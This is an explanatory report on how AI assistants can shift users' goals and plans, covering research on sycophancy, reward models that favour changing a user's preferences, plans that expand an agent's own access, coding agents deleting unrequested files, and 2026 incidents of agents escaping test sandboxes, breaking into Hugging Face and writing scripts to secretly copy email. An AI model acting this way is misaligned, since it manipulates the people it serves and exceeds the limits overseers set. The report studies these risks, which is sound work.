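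Sharma and colleagues argue that people who act on distorted beliefs or borrowed values end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs or values. However, their data consist of single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over several months. Their count of moderate and severe cases in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they can't tell whether the models changed, users came to trust the models more, or different people started sending feedback. It is plausible that months of reliance alter a person's goals, but these studies haven't tested this directly.

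### Influence and manipulation

If the model shows the shop owner, with figures from her own accounts, that repairs earn her more per hour than sales, and she decides to expand the workshop, it has changed what she wants. Hardly anyone would object, because it gave her relevant reasons that she could check. If it tells her falsely that the shop across town is about to close, or praises her business instincts until she agrees to a plan she would otherwise have doubted, it has manipulated her, because its influence depended on her not seeing how it worked. A useful test is whether she would still change her mind if she knew exactly how the model had persuaded her.

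Manipulation doesn't require intent on this test. Crook similarly calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as though it were maximising a measure that depends on the person acting against their higher-order goals, whatever its designers meant. Crook's main example is a video site's recommender system, which does better by its own measure when people watch for longer than they would like. Crook argues that people are especially exposed to such systems because they don't recognise them as agents. Someone who meets a growling dog on a run slows down and thinks about how to get past, but a list of recommended videos doesn't provoke the same caution because it has no body and never moves by itself. Crook admits that this last step is the most contentious and that the evidence for it is only suggestive. It may apply less well to a chatbot, because a chatbot talks.

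Facts and reasons don't always clearly separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Nobody has time to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Perhaps a person who hears more arguments is more likely to hear the one that ought to convince them, which would be legitimate as long as the argument was sound. Or perhaps people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case even a conversation full of true statements would be uncomfortably similar to flattery.

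*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of even harder cases. Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want a recommender system to show him any. If it did, he would come to believe in them, want more, and be glad that the system had started. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it did, she would feel energetic, want more nudges, and approve of the trainer nudging her even when she was tired.

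Most people think the system should leave Bob alone, and many think the trainer should nudge Diana. But Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same ratings: minus 100 for the intervention beforehand, plus 100 for it afterwards, and 10 for being left alone, rated beforehand. Any rule based only on people's ratings before and after must treat Bob and Diana the same way, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

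Crook's notion of a higher-order goal helps distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana decided in January that she wanted to get fit, the nudge serves a goal she already had, and her reluctance to get off the sofa is a passing preference. Bob never made a considered decision to become a conspiracy theorist. The answer is less clear if Diana has thought about exercise and still prefers the sofa. Carroll and colleagues point out that a trainer who persists would then risk being paternalistic, however grateful she might be later.

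The distinction also depends on some reflection that the system didn't shape. Once converted, Bob could conclude after long thought that he values the truth about secret societies above most other things. If he does that thinking in conversation with the system that converted him, his considered goals are no better a guide than his ratings. This is a particular problem for composites, because the person may use the model to reconsider the goals they are supposed to supply to it.

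### How training can reward a changed user

Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to them. People compare answers, and the developer builds a second model that predicts which answers they will prefer, then trains the chatbot to score well with that model. This makes the chatbot good at producing what people approve of, which is much of what makes it obedient. The chatbot can get more approval either by helping people better or by making them easier to please.

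The usual mathematics leaves out the second way because it assumes that what the person wants is fixed. It describes a task as a series of situations, a choice of actions in each, a rule for what happens next, and a reward function that scores each step. The aim is the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers everything in the person that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the system can change the standard by which the person scores its later actions.

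They give a small two-step example, which the bicycle shop can illustrate. Each week the agent can either do the work the owner asked for or try to persuade her that the number of visitors to her website is what really counts. If it persuades her, her view has changed by the following week. Before the change, she gives a week of the work she asked for 5 points and a week of persuasion 0. Afterwards she rates both higher, at 25 and 20 points.

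| Week one | Week two | Approval she gives at the time | Both weeks by her original standards | Both weeks by the convert's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | Plain work | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Persuasion | Plain work | 0 + 25 = 25 | 5 | 45 |
| Plain work | Persuasion | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Persuasion | Persuasion | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 | 40 |

An agent that maximises the approval it receives over the two weeks persuades the owner in the first week and does the work in the second, which earns 25 points instead of the 10 it would get for working both weeks. Yet she prefers two weeks of plain work both before and after she is persuaded. Her original self scores plain work at 10 and the persuasion plan at 5, and her persuaded self scores them at 50 and 45. The agent's total goes up only because her standards become more generous halfway through. Over ten weeks, the highest-scoring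 plan is to persuade her for nine weeks and do the work in the tenth, because in the example she returns to her old standards whenever the agent stops persuading her. That plan earns 185 points, compared with 50 for plain work.

Even if the convert is happier, the agent may not have done her a favour. Saying that it did would mean treating 25 points from one version of her as worth five times as much as 5 points from the other, and there is no obvious reason to believe that the two scales match. Carroll and colleagues think a system should leave a person unchanged when every version of that person would prefer it.

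The paper also proves a more general result for a simplified class of cases, in which the person has two possible states, a change from one to the other is permanent, and the effects of actions are certain. If the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then over a long enough period the plan that earns the most approval always includes changing them. The theorem doesn't show that any particular training process finds that plan.

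There are signs that the reward exists in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. In a test on artificial prompts, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* also rated the flattering model's answers more highly. If developers train on these ratings, the next model will probably flatter more, without anyone intending it.

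### Eight ways to define the right goal

It is difficult for developers to fix this by choosing a better target than momentary approval. Carroll and colleagues show why with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Even a perfectly obedient assistant has to decide whether to obey the earlier Alice or the later one. The researchers compared eight answers to the general question of whose judgement should count.

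| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to convert them, as in the shop |
| The person at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing, so even a single step of manipulation can pay |
| The person at the start | The system holds them to their first wishes and can still push them into a life they come to dislike |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them to grow beyond that, and may still push them in bad directions |
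| The person at each moment, as long as the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person at each moment, with the system looking one step ahead | Some kinds of influence pay at once, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person that someone picks as the right one | Someone has to pick, and the system can still lead the person away from that version |
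| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off by their own standards as without the system | Doing nothing is often the only option that satisfies everyone |

The third row is the least intuitive, since a system that serves only the person's original wishes seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he knows it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this wish encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original wish.

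The last row is the researchers' own proposal, and it works well in some cases. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But the system can't help Diana, because her tired self objects to the nudge and the rule lets a single objection block it.

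All eight definitions either allow influence that people would object to or are so cautious that the system is of little use. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They use tiny examples, which prove that each definition can fail but don't show how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

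### Training on single steps

A common reply is that the trouble comes from adding up approval over time. If training rewards each answer only for the immediate reaction, the system has no reason to make its judge more generous. The shop example supports this. In any given week, plain work earns 5 points and persuasion earns 0, so an agent trained one week at a time does the plain work and the owner keeps her aims. An agent trained over one or two steps also leaves Bob alone. Converting him loses 100 points at the first step, and over two steps it earns a total of 0 points, against 20 for leaving him alone. Converting him earns more only over three steps, at 100 points against 30. A short horizon also rules out some kinds of influence altogether, because a system can't learn a plan that takes more steps than its training covers.

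Carroll and colleagues accept all this but deny that it solves the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets the click at once, and the loss of trust comes too late for a short-sighted system to take into account. A longer horizon is better here, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring one. Sycophancy needs no planning either, because a flattering answer gets a better rating straight away.

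It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a video site always recommends whatever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, then retrains its predictions on the results and repeats this many times. The site chooses only one recommendation at a time, but its prediction already includes everything the viewer does afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process arrives at the same strategy as a system that plans for the long term. Real sites don't follow this process exactly, and nobody has yet measured how much that reduces the effect.

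Training on single steps therefore weakens the model's incentive to change people deliberately over time, and probably removes the most worrying plans. It does much less to counter small immediate rewards for agreement, whose effects can add up without any plan because the person in a composite keeps coming back. The model gives the shop owner a slightly too encouraging answer today because encouraging answers did well in training, and tomorrow it encourages the slightly bolder version of the idea that she brings back.

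## Plans the user did not make

A person can keep the aims she started with and still end up pursuing something else, because somebody has to turn an aim into a list of things to do. When a bicycle shop owner types "raise sales" and gets back two pages of steps, the model has chosen how to pursue her aim. She can accept, change or refuse the steps, but she is judging a plan she didn't work out, and she sees only as much of the reasoning as the model shows her.

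People were arguing about whether this is a safe way to use a very capable machine long before anybody had one.

### The exchange of 2012

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent machines and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed that a superintelligent machine acting on a goal would be extremely dangerous, and he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the goal. But he objected that the institute concentrated on making such machines safe and ignored a safer kind.

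His example of the safer kind was Google Maps. It was far better than he was at planning routes, but it only scored the possible routes and displayed the best one. If he didn't like the route, he could change the settings and get another.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing in one instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some other actions that would also score well. He thought nearly all software already worked like tools. He saw no reason to expect a program that only reports its calculation to trick anyone, because it gains nothing from the user's choice.

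Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that the danger can lie in the plan that a person then carries out. Suppose a planning machine displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user asks why, but no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. Chess is a milder case. If a chess computer advises moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. In both cases the user can do little except refuse the advice or take it on trust.

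Requiring that the user understand the plan doesn't help much, because the machine then needs some standard for choosing its words. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies, accurately, that he will soon die of it. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't got far in stating precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion. And he doubted that tools were the natural form of software, since a car doesn't ask its driver before applying stability control. (The essayist Gwern Branwen later made an economic argument that agents would win.)

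### The argument in three premises

None of this requires a machine with bad intentions. The argument needs only the following:

1. The model searches a very large number of possible plans.
2. The score by which it ranks them leaves out something the user cares about.
3. The user can't foresee what the plan at the top would do.

If all three hold, the best-scoring plan may well be a harmful one, and the user may carry it out.

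The size of the search matters because ordinary plans have a track record. If the agent compares only the four ideas any shopkeeper would think of, the winner will probably be tolerable, since other shops have tried all four. If it compares ten thousand, some will score very well on six weeks' sales by methods no sensible person would use, such as pricing bicycles below cost or taking deposits for stock the shop can't get.

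Suppose that each plan's score is its real worth plus an error from whatever the score leaves out, and that worth and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, the highest-scoring of four plans will then look better than it is by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the highest-scoring of ten thousand by about 2.7. The winner's real worth is above average by the same amounts, so in this simple case a wider search gives the owner a better plan, but one that falls further short of its score. The shortfall is larger if a few plans have enormous errors, as selling below cost does, because a wide search will find those plans and rank them first.

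The premise about the score has held up less well than the others. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum post, asked who had been right in 2012. One commenter recalled an older story about a machine told to fill a cauldron, which goes to absurd lengths to make sure it is full. The commenter thought that a robot running on a modern language model would fill the cauldron without flooding the room, and would stop if asked. Training on human writing gives language models a good idea of what people usually mean.

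This is a strong objection to the original scenario, in which an engineer writes the score by hand and forgets something. But a model can only fill in what most people would want. If the owner opened the shop because she likes mending bicycles and never mentions it, the model can't infer that from common sense. Another commenter added that none of this helps if someone builds a machine that plans extremely hard towards one simple goal.

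The owner can understand most sales plans, so she is much better placed than Yudkowsky's cancer patient to foresee the consequences of a plan. This is a good reason to worry less about bicycle shops than about drug design.

### The planner as part of the plan

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the best plan an AI tool can find for almost any goal is to turn the tool itself into an agent with that goal. He assumed that the tool must find the best plan using whatever its owner has, such as money, energy and influence. The owner also has the AI, which may be the most useful resource of all. The plan needn't openly propose making the tool an agent. It might do so as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

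Armstrong had made part of the case two years earlier in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He pointed out that most plans would go better if the AI supervised them, so the ranking would favour plans that bring the user back for more advice, even if the AI had no goal of being consulted.

Commenters on the 2014 post raised reasonable doubts. One thought a tool told to do a finite task and stop would never create an agent, since an agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. Another commenter complained that the hypotheticals were vague, arguing that future tools will probably descend from generations of tools that never did anything of the sort. Armstrong conceded that he had a toy example and that finding out how far it generalised would be a much longer project.

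The bicycle shop is a fair test of the argument. Here is a sales plan that a competent agent might give the owner in week two, when it can already edit the website.

| Step in the plan | What the agent would need | Whether the owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the product pages | Nothing new | There is nothing to notice |
| Send past customers a newsletter | The customer list, and permission to send email in her name | Yes, when it asks for the list |
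| Match the prices of the shop across town | Permission to change prices without asking, since the rival may change its own at night | Probably, though it looks like a convenience |
| Answer customers within the hour | Her inbox | Yes, but she may forget that the bank and the landlord write to the same address |
| Review the results every Monday and adjust the plan | The order records, and a schedule that starts the agent without her | Perhaps not, because it reads like good management |

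Four of the five steps give the agent more access, and each is sensible. She would see most of the permissions one at a time, as the agent asked for them, but she would be less likely to see the total, which is roughly the arrangement she has by week six. This is the mildest of Armstrong's outcomes, in which people just keep coming back.

It doesn't prove him right, though. An honest human consultant with no interest in further work would also recommend a Monday review, because reviews help. From the plan alone, the owner can't tell whether it includes the access because it's needed for sales or because the search favored its own services. She could learn more by asking for the best plan that requires no new access. If that plan is nearly as good, she didn't need to hand over the inbox.

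### Incomplete requests, favoured plans and exceeded limits

When a plan turns out badly, it helps to know which of three things happened, since the remedies differ.

The request may have left something out. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post imagined a machine with two modules, each for a different type of problem. The user has a problem of the first type and asks for the cheapest possible solution, so the machine sells the other module on eBay to cut the cost, even though the user may have a problem of the other type tomorrow. The machine did what the user asked, and the user could have prevented the sale by adding one sentence to the request, had they thought of it.

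Alternatively, the model may favour some plans over others whatever the user says. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place, and in nearly every list of start-up ideas.

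Trabelsi and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, so these counts alone don't prove a bias. Start-up founders, for example, may have been getting good advice. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers asked the models to estimate salaries and changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to a matching one in AI. The estimates rose by about 10 per cent, whereas the real salaries in the matched pairs differed by less than 3 per cent. Armstrong's conclusion could therefore hold for a simpler reason. A model may recommend more AI to the shop owner because it overrates AI, without any search over plans.

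Such preferences can be hard to spot in small technical choices. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, by Amplifying, a company that sells this kind of measurement to software makers, describes tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on new projects where no prompt named a product. For taking payments, the agent always picked Stripe. That may be a fine choice, but an owner who asks for card payments on her website probably won't realise that the agent chose a provider. Writing a fuller request wouldn't help her unless she already knew the alternatives.

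Finally, the model may do more than the user asked. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give the example of a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted the passwords.

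Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads something sensitive. They ran about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless tasks. In the paired comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of cases when they removed only that paragraph.

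The software around the model mattered even more than the model. Three products that let the agent carry on by default had rates between 5.4 and 27.7 per cent, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent. These numbers don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers set traps in every task and kept only the tasks in which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one. The researchers also cite real losses, including a company whose coding agent erased its live database and the backup together in 2026.

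An agent can also exceed a request by reading more than it needs to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which go beyond the day's goals. In some of these the agent does something, such as phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call, and in others it looks at something, such as the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. An agent could read too much of the bicycle shop's inbox in the same way, and the owner would be less likely to notice, since reading leaves everything where it was.

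Overstepping is more than a problem of incomplete requests, even though one extra paragraph removed it in the paired tests. A person asked to tidy your desk doesn't need a written warning about your passport. Users can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so an obedient model has to work out most of its limits for itself.

### Agents that broke explicit limits

Several incidents in 2026 show that models don't always respect a boundary that somebody has stated or built, though those tests might suggest they do. *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, published by Hindustan Times in November, gives an overview. In the best-known incident, in July, agents built on experimental OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test when they got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts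 AI models and data, apparently looking for help with the test. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which models under evaluation reached real systems because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, the real business the model reached had a similar name to its fictional target. That looks more like confusion than defiance, and the people who set up the test share the blame.

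The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. More people were using agents and more were looking for incidents, so the rise doesn't show that individual agents had become less reliable. According to volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), a Czech news report, California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleged that the company had acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the state's account.

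No one has shown that the agents in the July incident had a grand aim of their own. The incident matters for composites because the agents pursued a goal people had given them past the limits that the same people had set. Obedience therefore has two parts, pursuing the user's goal and staying within the user's limits, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Carlsmith's point about instrumental goals also applies here, since information and access are useful for many goals, including passing a test.

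Another incident doesn't fit this explanation. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions in the text they read, but wasn't certain. Nothing in the published description suggests copying the email would have helped with a task.

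These were mostly experimental systems in tests that invited them to attack things, so the results don't show that a shop owner's agent, writing product pages for winter tyres, is likely to break into anything. But they make it unwise to assume that a model will always obey, and some organisations no longer do. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes banks that now limit how long their agents can work and keep passwords out of their reach, although no bank had suffered such an incident. The shop owner could do something similar by giving her agent a separate email address.

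### Comparing, explaining and testing

Karnofsky's side has a good practical reply to all this. Before acting on a plan, a person can ask for others and compare them, ask for reasons, and try the plan on a small scale. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, as Karnofsky argued, and a tool leaves room for feedback at every step. Drexler's case for AI services supports the same reply. The shop owner can send the newsletter to fifty customers and drop it if they complain. This reply assumes that users sometimes reject a plan.

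Comparing plans helps only if they differ in ways that matter to the owner. If the model scores every plan by sales, all four plans will omit the workshop, and the owner can pick the best of them without noticing. Armstrong's 2012 post describes a more extreme case, in which the list contains endless variations on a few terrible ideas and omits the good plan. He granted that even this would be informative, since people could correct the system and ask again.

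A deeper problem with explanations is that a real plan has hundreds of small steps, so the user relies on a summary, and somebody has to decide what makes a summary good. Armstrong saw that judging a summary by whether people later agree with it brings back the trouble with approval, since the system can do well by changing the people. A commenter replied that a tool need not aim for agreement, because it can search for the plan that would work best and then report it accurately. The distinction is sound, and such a tool would have no incentive to mislead, but today's chatbots don't fit the description neatly because they are trained on people's reactions.

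It is also unsafe to ask a model to evaluate its own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' experiences, lists self-evaluation bias as a failure, with the example of a programmer who asked an assistant, in the same chat, to review the code it had just written. Another user had to stop a session and undo changes the agent had made before the user noticed.

The user's power to stop a plan halfway also affects which plans the planner chooses. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post suggested that it would make plans more reasonable, because a planner that takes the user's reactions into account will avoid anything the user would refuse to do. Armstrong was more pessimistic, arguing that plans people would abandon midway score badly, so the top-scoring plans will be those that nobody wants to stop until it's too late. Both conclusions follow from the same premise, and which matters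 more depends on whether the harm shows early enough for the user to object.

Small trials are the best protection of the three, but they fail when a plan can't be tried in part or takes years to show its effects. The shop owner can test a newsletter, but she can't let her mechanic go as a trial and count on getting him back. A general staff can rehearse an invasion with maps and computers, but it sees the enemy's actual response only once. The man who asks his model whether to leave his wife can get a list of options with reasons for each, but he can't try a small version of the plan first.

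## Who keeps the work going between steps

A small trial protects the shop owner only if somebody looks at the result and is willing to stop. Suppose her newsletter goes to fifty customers, two buy something and nine unsubscribe. Someone has to remember that the point was to raise sales, notice that the newsletter probably failed, decide whether to try a different one, and at some point give up on newsletters. Persistence consists of these four jobs, which a person and a model can share in different ways.

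| Job | Week one | Week six |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the aim | The owner | The notes that the agent saves each night |
| Noticing failure | The owner, who looks at the orders every morning | The agent, from the order records, and the owner when she reads the summary |
| Trying again | The owner, who types another request | The schedule, which starts the agent again |
| Deciding when to stop | The owner, who can simply not come back | Nobody, until the owner cancels the schedule |

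The last row matters most for safety. In week one, the work stops if the owner does nothing, so her website stays unchanged while she has flu. In week six, the work continues without her, so a bad discount on inner tubes would run until she is well enough to check.

### What the person's part protects

The owner's limited time also caps how much the pair can do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, in which the user wrote a prompt and the agent worked until it stopped. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, so a typical session had roughly forty, and then a person had to start the next one.

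This cap is already loosening among the heaviest users. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long agents run in the company's research organisation with how long its people work. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the people's. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and a growing number of researchers kept four or more agents running at once.

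A person who keeps coming back may also notice when the work drifts from its goal. Each morning the owner compares what happened with what she wanted, while the agent compares it with whatever it wrote in its notes. If Tuesday's notes record that the discount is working because orders rose, Wednesday's run starts from that conclusion, and the agent may never consider profit.

Small failures also add up. If a nightly run succeeds nine times in ten, and each night's result is independent of the others, the chance that all 42 runs in a six-week plan succeed is about 1 per cent. Even an agent that could work perfectly for hours would need someone, or something, to catch a failed run before the next one builds on it.

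Trying again has its own risk, because an agent has to tell a fault from a limit. If the website rejects a change to the payment page, the cause may be a typing error or a rule that someone put there on purpose. The agent should try another route if the cause is a typing error, but not if it is a rule. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July kept trying other routes when they should have stopped. A person who has to come back and retype the request at least has a moment to consider whether the cause is a fault or a limit.

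Human persistence also has faults, the most common of which is giving up too early. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, users who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned 19 per cent without any code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Anthropic's classifier inferred expertise from the transcript, so some of those users may have looked like novices because the session went badly. Still, plenty of worthwhile work probably fails because people get frustrated and stop.

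The owner can limit the agent without doing everything herself. She can cap what it spends each night and how often it retries, and she can make the schedule expire every Friday unless she renews it. With the expiry, the work again stops if she says nothing, as it did in week one, but this protects her only if she looks at the results before renewing.

### How long a task a model can finish

Handing persistence to a model makes sense only if the model can finish long tasks. The best-known measure of this ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) focuses on task length because agents often struggled more to string many actions together than to do any single step.

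METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. It pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

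A two-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance at a task that would take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, as many readers assume, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance is an average across tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. What it counts as a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

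Time horizons have risen so fast that METR no longer has enough long tasks to measure the longest ones reliably. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because, when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, few tasks remain near the point where its success rate should fall to 50 per cent, so the estimate depends on how the curve continues past the data.

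METR has since tried to extend the collection. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful.

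The weakness at judgement affects persistence. When a task has an automatic check, a model can easily notice failure and try again. Deciding whether a line of work is still worth pursuing requires judgement, and often nobody can check that decision for months. Current models are therefore probably better suited to keeping the owner's work going than to deciding when she should drop it.

Two reanalyses tested the reliability of time-horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks turned out to be almost equally hard for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness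 check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The trend was much more reliable than any single estimate. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but an error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

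### How long agents work before they stop

In practice, people let agents work for far shorter stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured turns in Claude Code from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

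The figure rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work. Experienced users also approve its actions automatically more often. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between then and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined tasks.

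Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less help or that people were paying less attention. The first explanation is more likely, since the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, although a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

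The agent also stops on its own. Anthropic gives no overall figure for the share of stops the agent initiates, but Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 pauses and 500,000 interruptions.

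| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
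| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of these pauses give the user a real decision, while others are closer to requests for access. Anthropic treats them as a form of oversight, and they do bring the person back into the work. But the model chooses when to pause, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may choose the wrong moment or ask unnecessary questions. It also has no reason to pause when it is confident in a wrong interpretation of a goal such as "raise sales".

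METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, was nearly five hours, but the gap between that and the 45 minutes doesn't by itself show that people use a small fraction of what the agent can do, because the two numbers measure different things. METR's is the difficulty of a task, in human working time, and Anthropic's is time on the clock, which shrinks as models get faster. METR also tests agents with no human present and no real consequences, whereas Claude Code's users interrupt, answer questions and mostly ask for small things. Anthropic still thinks that users allow agents less freedom than the agents could handle, but the evidence for this is the smooth rise and the fall in interventions more than the gap between the two numbers.

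Turn length also doesn't capture the whole shift. A user who sends twenty short prompts in an afternoon is supplying the persistence, however capable the agent. In the later Anthropic study, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it. When the agent also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, against about 8 when the user kept control of the details. But both sets of figures come from interactive sessions. Anthropic says that a substantial share of activity involves no person trading prompts with the agent, and that it still needs a way to measure this use. The shop's nightly schedule would be in that unmeasured share.

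### Research on AI as the leading case

The companies that build AI models have probably handed more long tasks to AI than anyone else, and they have begun to publish figures about it. These are self-reported, and the companies have a commercial interest in what the figures show.

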